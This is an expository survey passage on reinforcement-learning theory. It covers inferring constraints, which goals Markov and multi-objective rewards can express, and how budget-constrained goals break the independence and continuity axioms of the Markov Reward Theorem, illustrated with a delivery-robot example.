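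The same work proves that inferring only a reward cannot guarantee safety. In the delivery robot example, an agent that learned a reward from a safe, coin-tossing demonstrator could still always drive fast because of the tie.

Constraints might also transfer to new tasks better than penalties do. A speed limit is the same for every car, but the penalty needed to make a driver obey it depends on the car and on how rushed the driver is. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the related argument that a method for inferring rewards must account for safety explicitly for the rewards to transfer efficiently to new tasks.

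*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a direct test of whether inferred constraints transfer between robots. The researchers inferred constraints from a simulated four-legged robot and applied them to two others, a simple robot that moved in a circle and a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Agents that followed these constraints performed as well as experts, while agents that followed constraints from two rival methods earned less reward than an agent that ignored constraints. This is good evidence that constraints can transfer between different bodies and rewards, but weaker evidence that they transfer better than penalties, because the rival methods also inferred constraints.

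Inferred constraints can also contain errors that affect a new task. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) used 20 demonstrations on a six-by-six grid. Half came from an expert that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm correctly marked water as forbidden, but it also forbade several harmless squares that neither expert had visited. An agent following these constraints would avoid those squares even if its new destination were on one of them.

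## Which goals a reward function can express, 2021 to 2024

Szepesvári's argument covered one kind of goal, maximising a reward within a budget. From 2021, several groups of researchers asked more generally which goals a Markov reward can express. The answer depends on what counts as expressing a goal, and a Markov reward can express constrained goals under some definitions but not others.

### Three standards

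The weakest standard requires only that the desired policy be optimal, which even a reward of zero everywhere achieves.

A stricter standard requires the desired policy to be the only optimal one. A designer can meet it for any deterministic policy by rewarding only the actions that the policy prescribes, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question "rather trivial" under this standard. A constrained goal meets the standard if its best policy is deterministic, but does not if the agent has to randomise. Even when the goal meets it, the designer has to solve the constrained problem before writing the reward.

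The strictest standard requires the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. Skalse and Abate prefer it because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to compare imperfect policies correctly. For a constrained goal, the ranking should put every policy that stays within the budget above every policy that exceeds it, and order those within the budget by their expected reward.

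A goal can pass the second test and fail the third. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes and a cost budget of 0.5. An empty path gives a reward of 10 at no cost, a long detour gives 4 at no cost, and a crowded pavement gives 6 at a cost of 1. The best policy is to always take the empty path, and the reward alone makes it the only optimal policy.

No scalar reward can reproduce the full ranking. A robot that tosses a fair coin between the detour and the pavement earns 5 at a cost of 0.5, so it stays within the budget and should rank above a robot that always takes the detour. Under any scalar reward, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two routes, so the coin toss can rank above the detour only if the pavement does too. But always taking the pavement exceeds the budget, so it should rank below the detour.

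| What the reward must do | When it can express a constrained goal |
|---|---|
| Make the desired policy optimal | Always |
| Make the desired policy the only optimal one | When that policy is deterministic |
| Rank all policies correctly | Only in degenerate cases, such as a budget that every policy meets |

### Sets and rankings of acceptable behaviour

Abel, Dabney and colleagues began the systematic study of these questions in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. They considered three kinds of task:

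- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.
- A partial ranking of policies, in which Alice may leave some pairs uncompared.
- A partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, Alice may want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty.

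They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express, and gave two examples, each with two states and two actions.

In the steady-state example, Alice wants Bob to take the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. Bob starts in the left state, and the second action never takes him to the right state. A policy that differs from Alice's only in the right state therefore earns the same as hers from the start under any reward, so no reward can make Alice's policy the only optimal one. This is a weak objection to scalar reward because Bowling and colleagues interpret a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, and these two policies produce the same outcomes.

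The entailment example is more serious. Alice wants Bob to use each of his two actions in exactly one of the two states, and doesn't mind which action goes where. Suppose Bob alternates between the states whatever he does. The value of a policy is then the sum of the contributions from his action in each state. Between them, the two acceptable policies use each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total value. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, the unacceptable ones must have it too. Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help.

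A more natural task of this kind is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever that is. No reward based on Bob's position and action can make those four policies better than all others. If the state also records his last move, Alice can express the task by rewarding him for repeating it. In a 2022 summary of the work, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel and colleagues suggest that when a task has no suitable reward, the description of the state may be insufficient.

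These results do not directly cover the typical constrained problem. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, so the tasks they study can't require randomized ones. They mention Szepesvári's work on constrained MDPs as a direction beyond their study.

### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also gave algorithms that find a suitable reward, or report that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, and solves a linear program whose unknowns are the rewards. It compares the acceptable policies only with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. These comparisons are enough because an agent can reach an optimal policy from any other by improving its action in one state at a time, so if every policy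 just outside the set is worse than those inside, a policy further away can't be better.

Abel and colleagues used this algorithm to estimate how many tasks a reward can express. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in a small environment, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, a Markov reward could not express every set. The share it could express fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies within a set became less alike, although they warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

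The sets usually contained two policies. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies, and a reward can make exactly two of them optimal only if they differ in a single state. If they differ in more states, any reward that makes both optimal also makes some combination of the two optimal. Each policy differs in a single state from 8 of the other 80, so a reward can express at most one in ten pairs drawn uniformly at random.

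The experiment shows that many randomly chosen sets of policies are tasks that no reward function can express. But people rarely want two unrelated policies and nothing in between, so the result is weak evidence of how often reward functions fail to express people's actual goals.

The share was higher under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. If she makes all three acceptable policies optimal, the fourth becomes optimal too. But if she gives the first action a higher reward in each state, the fourth policy comes last. The entailment example still can't be expressed under the looser standard, because two policies can't both be better than two others if the two pairs have the same total value.

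In another experiment, the algorithm designed a reward for a grid world with a goal, a fire and slippery floors. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire moved at right angles to the direction it needed to go until a slip carried it forward. An ordinary learning algorithm quickly learned one of these policies from the designed reward. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. A single reward can therefore sometimes convey caution precisely, but here Alice first had to specify the cautious policies in full.

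### Several rewards with limits

Miura (2023) showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that budgets can express the entailment task. The solution amounts to counting how often the agent uses the second action, with a discount factor of 0.9, and requiring the count to be between 2 and 8. If the agent alternates between the states, a policy that never uses the second action has a count of 0, and one that always uses it has a count of 10. The two acceptable policies have counts of about 4.7 and 5.3, so they are the only deterministic policies within the limits.

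Miura treats each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space, and each limit on an expected total divides that space along a flat boundary. A set of limits can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when no unacceptable point lies in the convex hull of the acceptable points (the smallest convex shape containing them). When this holds, one limit per unacceptable policy is enough. A single reward with a single threshold works only under the stronger condition that the convex hulls of the acceptable and unacceptable points do not overlap.

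If all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one, some set of limits always works. This is because deterministic policies are corners of the polytope of occupancy measures, and a corner never lies between other points in it. The condition on occupancy measures excludes the steady-state example, which neither one reward nor several can express.

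These conditions explain the example of the delivery robot from earlier sections, which can drive fast or slowly. Suppose its operator accepts only choosing between the two speeds by a fair coin toss. That policy lies midway between always driving fast and always driving slowly, so one threshold can't separate it from both. Two limits can, by requiring an expected cost of at least 0.5 and at most 0.5.

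Limits on expected totals also can't express some goals. An operator who wants the robot to be predictable might accept always driving fast or always driving slowly, but reject tossing a coin to choose between them. The coin toss's expected totals lie between those of the two acceptable policies, so it meets any limits that both of them meet.

So several rewards with limits are strictly more expressive than one reward, but they can't express everything. They may also be impractical, because the number of unacceptable policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. Miura gives no algorithm for checking the conditions. The approach also only divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so it leaves out the maximisation in a CMDP.

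### Rankings that require a weighted sum

Skalse and Abate considered goals that rank policies by their expected totals on several rewards. They proved that if any single Markov reward on the same states and actions reproduces such a ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A designer looking for a single reward therefore only needs to consider weighted sums.

Skalse and Abate compare this result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of several people. Suppose each person maximises an expected utility, the group does as well, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, the rewards take the place of the people. Their proof needs extra work because an MDP can have infinitely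 many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the probability distributions over them.

The theorem shows that no scalar reward can express the ranking for a constrained goal except in three degenerate cases: every policy meets the budget, no policy does better than just meeting it, or ranking policies by reward gives the same order as ranking them by low cost. In the original delivery robot example, if the robot drives fast with probability $q$, its value under any scalar reward is linear in $q$, so it rises throughout, falls throughout or stays level. But the operator's ranking rises until $q$ reaches 0.5 and then drops.

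Skalse and Abate rank over-budget policies from the smallest excess to the largest, an ordering that a CMDP does not specify. The conflict in the robot's case doesn't depend on that ordering, because it arises whenever every policy over the budget ranks below every policy within it.

The theorem also rules out maximising the smallest of several expected totals, and maximising the number of expected totals that reach a threshold, again with degenerate exceptions. Skalse and Abate suggest that this may be because the best action for such goals depends on how much of each reward the agent has already received. This explanation is doubtful for goals about expected totals, because for any policy with a memory, some stationary policy has the same expected totals. For example, an agent that can earn one unit of either of two rewards at each step can maximise the smaller expected total by tossing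 a fair coin every time. These goals are ruled out because they are not linear functions of the expected totals.

Markov rewards can't express some attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such preferences with a concave function of the total, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The value of the next unit then depends on how much the agent has already earned, but a Markov reward can't depend on past earnings. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce an increasing function of the total return unless the function only rescales the return and adds a constant.

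Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. An example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. Two robots might drive the same route without turning back, even though only one of them could have returned. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward typically can't express such tasks. An ordinary budget doesn't directly express them either, because it limits what the agent does on average.

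### When the reward keeps changing

If no fixed reward expresses a goal, a designer can change the reward during training. Zahavy and colleagues use this method to solve the convex MDPs introduced earlier, which minimise a convex function $f$ of the occupancy measure $x$. In an ordinary MDP, $f$ is linear. For imitation, $f$ is the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and an expert's. For a CMDP, $f$ is minus the expected reward if the policy is within the budget, and infinity otherwise.

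Zahavy and colleagues turn the problem into a game with a tool from convex analysis, the Fenchel conjugate:

$$f^*(\lambda) = \max_{x}\left(\lambda \cdot x - f(x)\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ assigns a price to each state-action pair, and $\lambda \cdot x$ is the agent's average price. A well-behaved convex function equals the conjugate of its conjugate, so the problem becomes

$$\min_{x} f(x) = \min_{x}\max_{\lambda}\left(\lambda \cdot x - f^*(\lambda)\right).$$

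One player chooses $\lambda$, and the policy player then faces an ordinary MDP with reward $-\lambda$. In a common version of the game, the first player sets $\lambda$ to the gradient of $f$ at the average of the policy player's past occupancy measures.

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, and its goal is to explore both evenly. The function to minimise is negative entropy, the sum of $x\ln x$ over the two actions, where $x$ is the share of time the agent has spent on each action so far. The reward for each action is $-\ln x - 1$. If the agent has spent three quarters of its time on one action, that action now earns about −0.71 and the other about 0.39, so the agent switches to the less-used action. As the shares even out, both rewards approach −0.31.

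The two actions are then equally good, as policies are at the optimal Lagrange multiplier in a constrained problem, so an agent that received only these final rewards would have no reason to explore evenly. During the game, the rewards change from round to round, which leads the agent to the right average even though its best response in each round is deterministic.

An infinite penalty for violating a constraint breaks the standard analysis, which assumes bounded rewards. Zahavy and colleagues therefore give each constraint its own multiplier. This works for convex constraints as well as linear ones. For example, a designer could cap the distance between the agent's behaviour and an expert's while the agent maximises some other reward.

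Reward is "enough" in this setting in that the policy player needs only an ordinary scalar reward and an ordinary learning algorithm. This is weaker than what the reward hypothesis claims, because the goal is expressed by the function $f$ that the price player uses rather than by the reward.

The guarantee holds only for convex goals. The operator who wants a predictable robot has a non-convex goal, because two acceptable policies average to an unacceptable one. Zahavy and colleagues can still run the game for non-convex goals, but it gives only upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value.

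### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Researchers have proposed many other ways to specify what an agent should do. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the second can.

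No formalism turned out to be both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Many pairs have no winner, because each formalism can express something that the other can't. This is true of any two of the following:

- regularised reinforcement learning, which includes entropy bonuses
- a nonlinear function of one expected total
- reward machines, which change the reward function as the agent completes parts of a task
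- linear temporal logic, which states conditions such as "eventually reach the goal"
- long-run average reward

Constrained objectives belong to a class that Subramani and colleagues call outer multi-objective reinforcement learning. The designer chooses $k$ rewards and any function $f$ of their expected totals $J_1$ to $J_k$:

$$J(\pi) = f\left(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_k(\pi)\right).$$

With one reward and one cost, $f$ can return the expected reward if the expected cost is within the budget, and a very low number minus the expected cost if it isn't. This reproduces the constrained ranking that Skalse and Abate studied. A generalised version of the class lets the designer rank the lists of totals without converting each list to a number.

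The inner version applies $f$ to the totals of each run and then takes the average. It suits a designer who wants to impose a fixed penalty on every run whose cost exceeds a limit. The outer version fits a standard CMDP, whose budget applies to the average over runs.

If the number of rewards is unlimited, the outer class can express any preference between stationary policies that depends only on how they behave in the states they reach. The designer can use one reward for each possible transition, which equals 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. The list of expected totals then gives the discounted frequency of every transition, which determines how a stationary policy behaves in every state it reaches, and the designer can rank these lists in any way. A shorter list may lose information, because two policies with the same totals must be ranked equally even if they behave differently.

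This much freedom makes the designer's job harder. Even a small environment with 20 states and 4 actions has up to 1,600 transitions, and the designer would have to say how to compare lists of 1,600 numbers. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general. A CMDP gives the designer some of the extra expressive power and can still be solved by linear programming, because it uses only a few rewards and a particularly simple function.

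### One number or several

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton hypothesised that intelligence can be "understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", as quoted in *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of slides about the work of Abel and colleagues. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues accepted that maximising reward may underpin intelligence but disputed that the reward can be a single number.

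Silver and colleagues need only some scalar reward whose pursuit, in a rich enough world, requires many abilities, so the inexpressible tasks above do not refute their argument. Balancing several objectives can be one of those abilities. For example, their squirrel has to weigh hunger against the danger from predators, even if its reward depends only on the food it eats over its lifetime.

Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger case about agents that serve people. People's priorities change, and an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adjust without relearning everything. An agent trained on one combined number may have lost the information it needs to do this. They also argue that scalar reward poses unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in one objective offset any finite amount of harm in another, while a constraint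 does not.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, offer some evidence on the practical side of this dispute. They compared Pareto Q-learning, which keeps rewards separate and learns many trade-offs in one run, with agents that combine the rewards into one number. In the Deep Sea Treasure task, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. The task has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, one for each treasure. Shah and Jeewa trained the combined-reward agents separately at each of 11 settings of the reward weights and averaged all results over ten trials.

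| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 |
| Tchebycheff scalarisation | 3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 |

Pareto Q-learning also settled after about 60,000 steps, while the other methods kept improving until about 150,000. These results support the argument about changing priorities, because a user could switch to almost any of the ten treasures without retraining the agent.

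These results are weaker evidence against weighted sums for someone who cares about averages and lets the agent randomise. The weighted sum found the nearest treasure, with a discounted value of 1 and a time penalty of 1, and the most valuable one, with a value of 18.61 and a time penalty of 8.64. Tchebycheff scalarisation sometimes found another solution, with a value of 13.71 and a time penalty of 8.33. A submarine that goes for the most valuable treasure on 72% of its dives and the nearest on the rest gets the same average value, with an average time penalty of only 6.5. The solutions that the weighted sum missed matter more to a user who makes a single dive or needs a predictable submarine.

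Shah and Jeewa also tested a larger task, Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of object. They could not use Pareto Q-learning, which stores a table of values for each state and action, because the task has too many. With 64 settings of the weights, the weighted sum found an average of 12 solutions and Tchebycheff scalarisation found 9. The weighted sum also had the larger hypervolume (71.4 against 49). Hypervolume is the volume of outcomes, measured from a fixed reference point, that a method's solutions match or beat. The Tchebycheff solutions were more varied, while those of the weighted sum clustered in certain regions. The better way of combining rewards depended on the task. Shah and Jeewa recommend methods that learn many trade-offs at once, but their experiments show a clear advantage for such a method only in the smaller task.

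## The rationality axioms that constrained goals break, 2019 to 2026

No scalar reward ranks policies the way a binding budget does, and economics offers a way to find out what is unusual about such rankings. Economists who study choice under uncertainty list axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable ranking of options should satisfy, and prove that a certain kind of numerical score reproduces a ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies every axiom. From 2019, several researchers extended this approach from single choices to reinforcement learning. A constrained goal must break at least one of the axioms, so anyone who defends the goal as rational has to explain why that axiom is dispensable.

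### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, published the standard axioms in the 1940s. The axioms concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Below, $A \succeq B$ means that lottery $A$ is at least as good as $B$, $A \succ B$ means that it is better, and $A \sim B$ means that the two are equally good. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. For all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$:

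- Completeness: $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
- Independence: for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succeq B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succeq pB + (1-p)C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$ from 0 to 1.

Completeness requires that a person can compare any two options, though the options may tie. Bowling and colleagues contrast being equally happy with an apple or a banana, which is a tie, with being unable to compare justice and mercy, which violates the axiom. Continuity requires that, for any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

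Independence is the most important axiom for constrained goals. In Bowling and colleagues' example, a person who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify the axiom in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it landed on chocolate, both gambles give the same result. Otherwise, the person would rather have chosen the gamble with the apple, so that gamble is better overall.

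Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ gives better lotteries higher numbers and satisfies

$$u\left(\sum_i p_i x_i\right) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. To construct $u$, give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If some other outcome is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, so the function is unique only up to its scale and its zero point.

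Under the equation, the utility of a mixture is an average of the utilities of its parts, so a mixture can never be better than its best part.

### From single choices to sequences

When an agent acts over time, an outcome is a whole history. The theorem gives each history a utility, but it treats histories as unrelated objects and doesn't break their utilities down into rewards for individual steps. Breaking them down requires further axioms about how the value of a history relates to the value of its parts.

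Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that ranks prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumed that earlier history doesn't affect the ranking, and added three axioms to the standard ones:

- Two policies are equally good if they differ only in situations that never arise. This excludes the steady-state example of Abel and colleagues, in which the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches.
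- The agent ranks plans for the future in the same way just before taking an action and just after, before it sees the result.
- What the agent does in the very distant future makes a vanishing difference to the value of a prospect.

These axioms imply that the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ is

$$U(s, a\pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}\left[U(s', \pi)\right],$$

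where $s'$ is the next state. This resembles the usual recursion for an MDP, but the discount $\Gamma$ can depend on the state and action. It can even exceed 1 in places, provided that the distant future still fades in the long run.

Pitis illustrates the need for a varying discount with an agent that walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back. Pitis values staying on the high path at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100, and also assigns values to several ways of descending. With a single discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the best plans make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

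For example, suppose that descending from the high path immediately is worth 70, waiting one step first is worth 60, and staying for ever is worth 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step spent waiting must have a reward of $60 - 0.9 \times 70 = -3$, but a reward of −3 at every step for ever has a discounted sum of −30, not 50. If each step on the high path instead has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, waiting once is worth $25 + 0.5 \times 70 = 60$ and staying for ever is worth 50.

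Pitis also proved that for any fixed discount factor below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct values to the best policy and to every departure from it by a single action. But that reward function can rank other policies in the wrong order. Pitis considers this potentially serious because an agent may never find the best policy. Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank all policies correctly for the same reason.

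Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplified the approach by ranking lotteries over finite sequences of transitions. They needed only one extra axiom, memorylessness, under which adding the same past to two possible futures doesn't change which future is better. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier that scales the value of everything after it.

Under memoryless preferences, a journey can be worse overall than another even if both of its halves are better, because a pleasant first half may have a small multiplier that shrinks the value of the second. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh showed that a stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier equal to 1, so the value of a sequence is a plain sum of rewards. They concluded that the usual sum of rewards may not be enough even for memoryless preferences.

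### The fifth axiom and the Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues dropped the assumption that the environment is Markov. Their agent or designer ranks lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions, including histories that may be impossible in a given environment. They looked for an axiom that would guarantee a Markov reward together with a discount between 0 and 1 for each transition.

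The axiom has to express the idea that placing a transition $t$ before two futures, $A$ and $B$, multiplies the difference in their value by $\gamma(t)$. An axiom about preferences can't mention differences in value directly, but mixtures can express them. For instance, $A$ is better than $B$ by as much as $C$ is better than $D$ when $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 D \sim \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 C$. The same method gives the axiom that Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference:

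$$w\,(t\cdot A) + (1-w)\,B \;\sim\; w\,(t\cdot B) + (1-w)\,A.$$

Here $t\cdot A$ means transition $t$ followed by $A$, and the probability $w$ is $1/(1+\gamma(t))$. If $\gamma(t)$ is 1, both sides are fair coin tosses between $A$ and $B$, and the axiom means that the agent doesn't care which one it has to wait for. If $\gamma(t)$ is one half, the delayed future has a probability of 2/3 and the immediate one 1/3. Delay halves the importance of a future, and being twice as likely exactly makes up for that.

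The Markov Reward Theorem states that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each transition such that the empty history has a utility of 0, every other history satisfies

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

and the expected value of $u$ reproduces the ranking. The main step of the proof is short. The first four axioms provide a utility function, which turns the fifth axiom into the equation $u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\left[u(A) - u(B)\right]$. Taking $B$ to be the empty history, with a utility of 0, leaves $u(t\cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(A)$. The reward for a transition is therefore the utility of that transition on its own.

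| Work | What the agent or designer ranks | Addition to the four axioms | Value of a step followed by a future worth $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Starting states paired with policies | Three axioms, and no effect of earlier history | $r + \Gamma u$, with $\Gamma$ positive |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Sequences of transitions | Memorylessness | $r + mu$, with $m$ positive |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Sequences of transitions | Additivity | $r + u$ |
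| Bowling and colleagues | Histories of observations and actions | Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | $r + \gamma u$, with $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 |

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds the reward and discount from a designer's comparisons. It sorts single transitions and repeated pairs from worst to best, then finds the utility of each by searching for its break-even point between the worst and the best. If a transition has a utility of 2 when it happens once and 3 when it happens twice in a row, its discount is $3/2 - 1$, or one half. This formula divides by the reward, so a transition with zero reward would need a different comparison.

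The theorem separates two ways in which a goal can fail to have a Markov reward. A ranking that satisfies the first four axioms but breaks the fifth can still be represented by a reward that depends on history. The reward for a new transition is the increase in the utility of the history so far. The entailment example, in which the agent should use each of two actions in exactly one of two states, breaks the fifth axiom. Whichever action the agent uses now, the other becomes better next time, but a discount that is never negative can't reverse the order of two futures. Breaking independence is more serious, because then even a reward that depends on the entire history can't reproduce the ranking.

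Bowling and colleagues first published the theorem at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their proof that every Markov reward satisfies the fifth axiom had a small gap because it considered only single histories, while the axiom also covers lotteries over histories. In a later revision, they closed the gap with a lemma that averages the equation for single histories. They also stated the theorem's conditions more clearly and added a formalisation in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem is therefore secure, but proving that the axioms are equivalent to having a reward does not show that goals ought to satisfy them. The revision leaves the discussion of constrained MDPs unchanged.

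### How a coin toss breaks independence

The delivery robot from the earlier example has a budget of 0.5. Let $F$ be always driving fast (reward 10, cost 1), $S$ be always driving slowly (reward 4, cost 0), and $M = \tfrac12 F + \tfrac12 S$ be tossing a fair coin to choose between them. $M$ is better than $S$ because both are within the budget and $M$ earns 7 on average instead of 4. $M$ is also better than $F$ because $F$ exceeds the budget.

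Each lottery is also a mixture of itself with itself, so the two comparisons can be written as

$$\tfrac12 F + \tfrac12 S \succ \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 S \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 F \succ \tfrac12 F + \tfrac12 F.$$

In the left-hand comparison, both sides contain half of $S$. Independence allows the operator to remove it, which leaves $F \succ S$. In the right-hand comparison, both sides contain half of $F$, and removing it leaves $S \succ F$. Driving fast would have to be both better and worse than driving slowly, so the operator's preferences break independence. (The axiom as stated covers "at least as good", but because it applies in both directions, it covers "better" too.)

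The proof requires only that the coin toss is better than each of the two policies it mixes. It doesn't depend on how the operator ranks policies that exceed the budget against one another, or even on whether always driving fast is worse than always driving slowly. The same argument applies to any goal for which randomising is strictly better than every deterministic policy.

If the best policy is deterministic, a constrained goal breaks independence only under an extra assumption about policies that exceed the budget. In the earlier three-route example, the best policy was to always take the empty path, and the contradiction arises only if the designer ranks every policy within the budget above every policy that exceeds it.

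Variance penalties, like budgets, break independence. Suppose a designer values a policy at its average total reward minus four times the variance. A guaranteed total of 2 is then better than a guaranteed total of 1, so by independence an even chance of 1 or 2 should also be better than a guaranteed 1. But the even chance is worth only $1.5 - 4 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. Bowling and colleagues attribute this problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding information to the state. This may make the right policy optimal in a particular environment, but it can't reproduce a ranking that breaks independence.

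### How a hard limit breaks continuity

Now suppose the operator does rank every policy within the budget above every policy over it. Then $M \succ S \succ F$, and continuity requires some mixture of $M$ and $F$ to be exactly as good as $S$. A mixture that gives $M$ with probability $p$ and $F$ otherwise has an expected cost of

$$0.5p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.5p.$$

This exceeds 0.5 for every $p$ below 1, so all of these mixtures are over budget and worse than $S$. At $p = 1$, the mixture is $M$, which is better than $S$. No mixture is exactly as good as $S$, so there is no break-even point.

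Continuity fails here because the budget is a hard limit. If the operator instead tolerates small excesses and subtracts 100 points for each unit of expected cost above 0.5, driving fast with probability 0.532 is about as good as always driving slowly, so there is a break-even point and continuity holds. Independence still fails, because the coin toss is still better than either always driving fast or always driving slowly. Dropping continuity alone, which leads to utilities in strict order of priority, therefore doesn't accommodate constrained goals.

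Bowling and colleagues give their own examples of both failures, using an agent that moves left (L) or right (R) twice. Restated with a cost and a budget of 0, their four histories are:

| History | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | 1 |
| LR | 0 | 1 |
| RL | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | −1 |

Their example of an independence violation is correct. An even mixture of RL and RR has an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0, so it is within the budget and is preferred to LL, which exceeds the budget. When each option is mixed equally with RR, both are within the budget. The option that was preferred now has an expected reward of 0.25, while the one containing LL has 0.5, so the preference reverses.

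Their example for continuity contains a mistake. It takes the same mixture of RL and RR as the best option, an even mixture of LR and RR as the middle one, and RR as the worst because RR supposedly breaks the constraint. But RR has a cost of −1, well within the budget, and the independence example relies on this. RR and the middle option both have an expected reward of 0 within the budget, so they are equally good and continuity holds. Replacing RR with LL as the worst option repairs the example. Any mixture of LL with the best option is over budget, however small the share of LL, so no mixture is exactly as good as the middle option. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion that a strict budget can break both axioms.

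### Whether independence is too strong

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal. Someone who considers the robot's goal sensible can instead conclude that independence is too strong a requirement for goals. The Markov Reward Theorem is compatible with both views, because it shows only that the goal is inconsistent with the five axioms taken together.

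The case for independence is easiest to see once the robot's coin has landed on "fast". For this delivery considered alone, driving fast is over the budget and driving slowly is not. The only justification for driving fast is that the coin might have landed on "slow". Bowling and colleagues argue that what an agent should do now should not depend on what could have happened but didn't. They find this principle harder to reject than independence. Constrained goals break it too, so an agent may want to change its plan midway.

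The operator can answer that if the robot tosses a coin before each of 1,000 deliveries, about 500 will actually be slow, and those make up for the fast ones. But this answer changes the goal to a limit on the actual number of complaints over many deliveries. If the limit is 500 complaints in 1,000 deliveries, the robot needs no randomness. It can alternate between fast and slow, which gives exactly 500 complaints and an average reward of 7. A budget on the expected number of complaints would also allow the robot to toss one coin at the start and drive fast on either all 1,000 deliveries or none. Few operators who worry about complaints would be indifferent between alternating and tossing a single coin.

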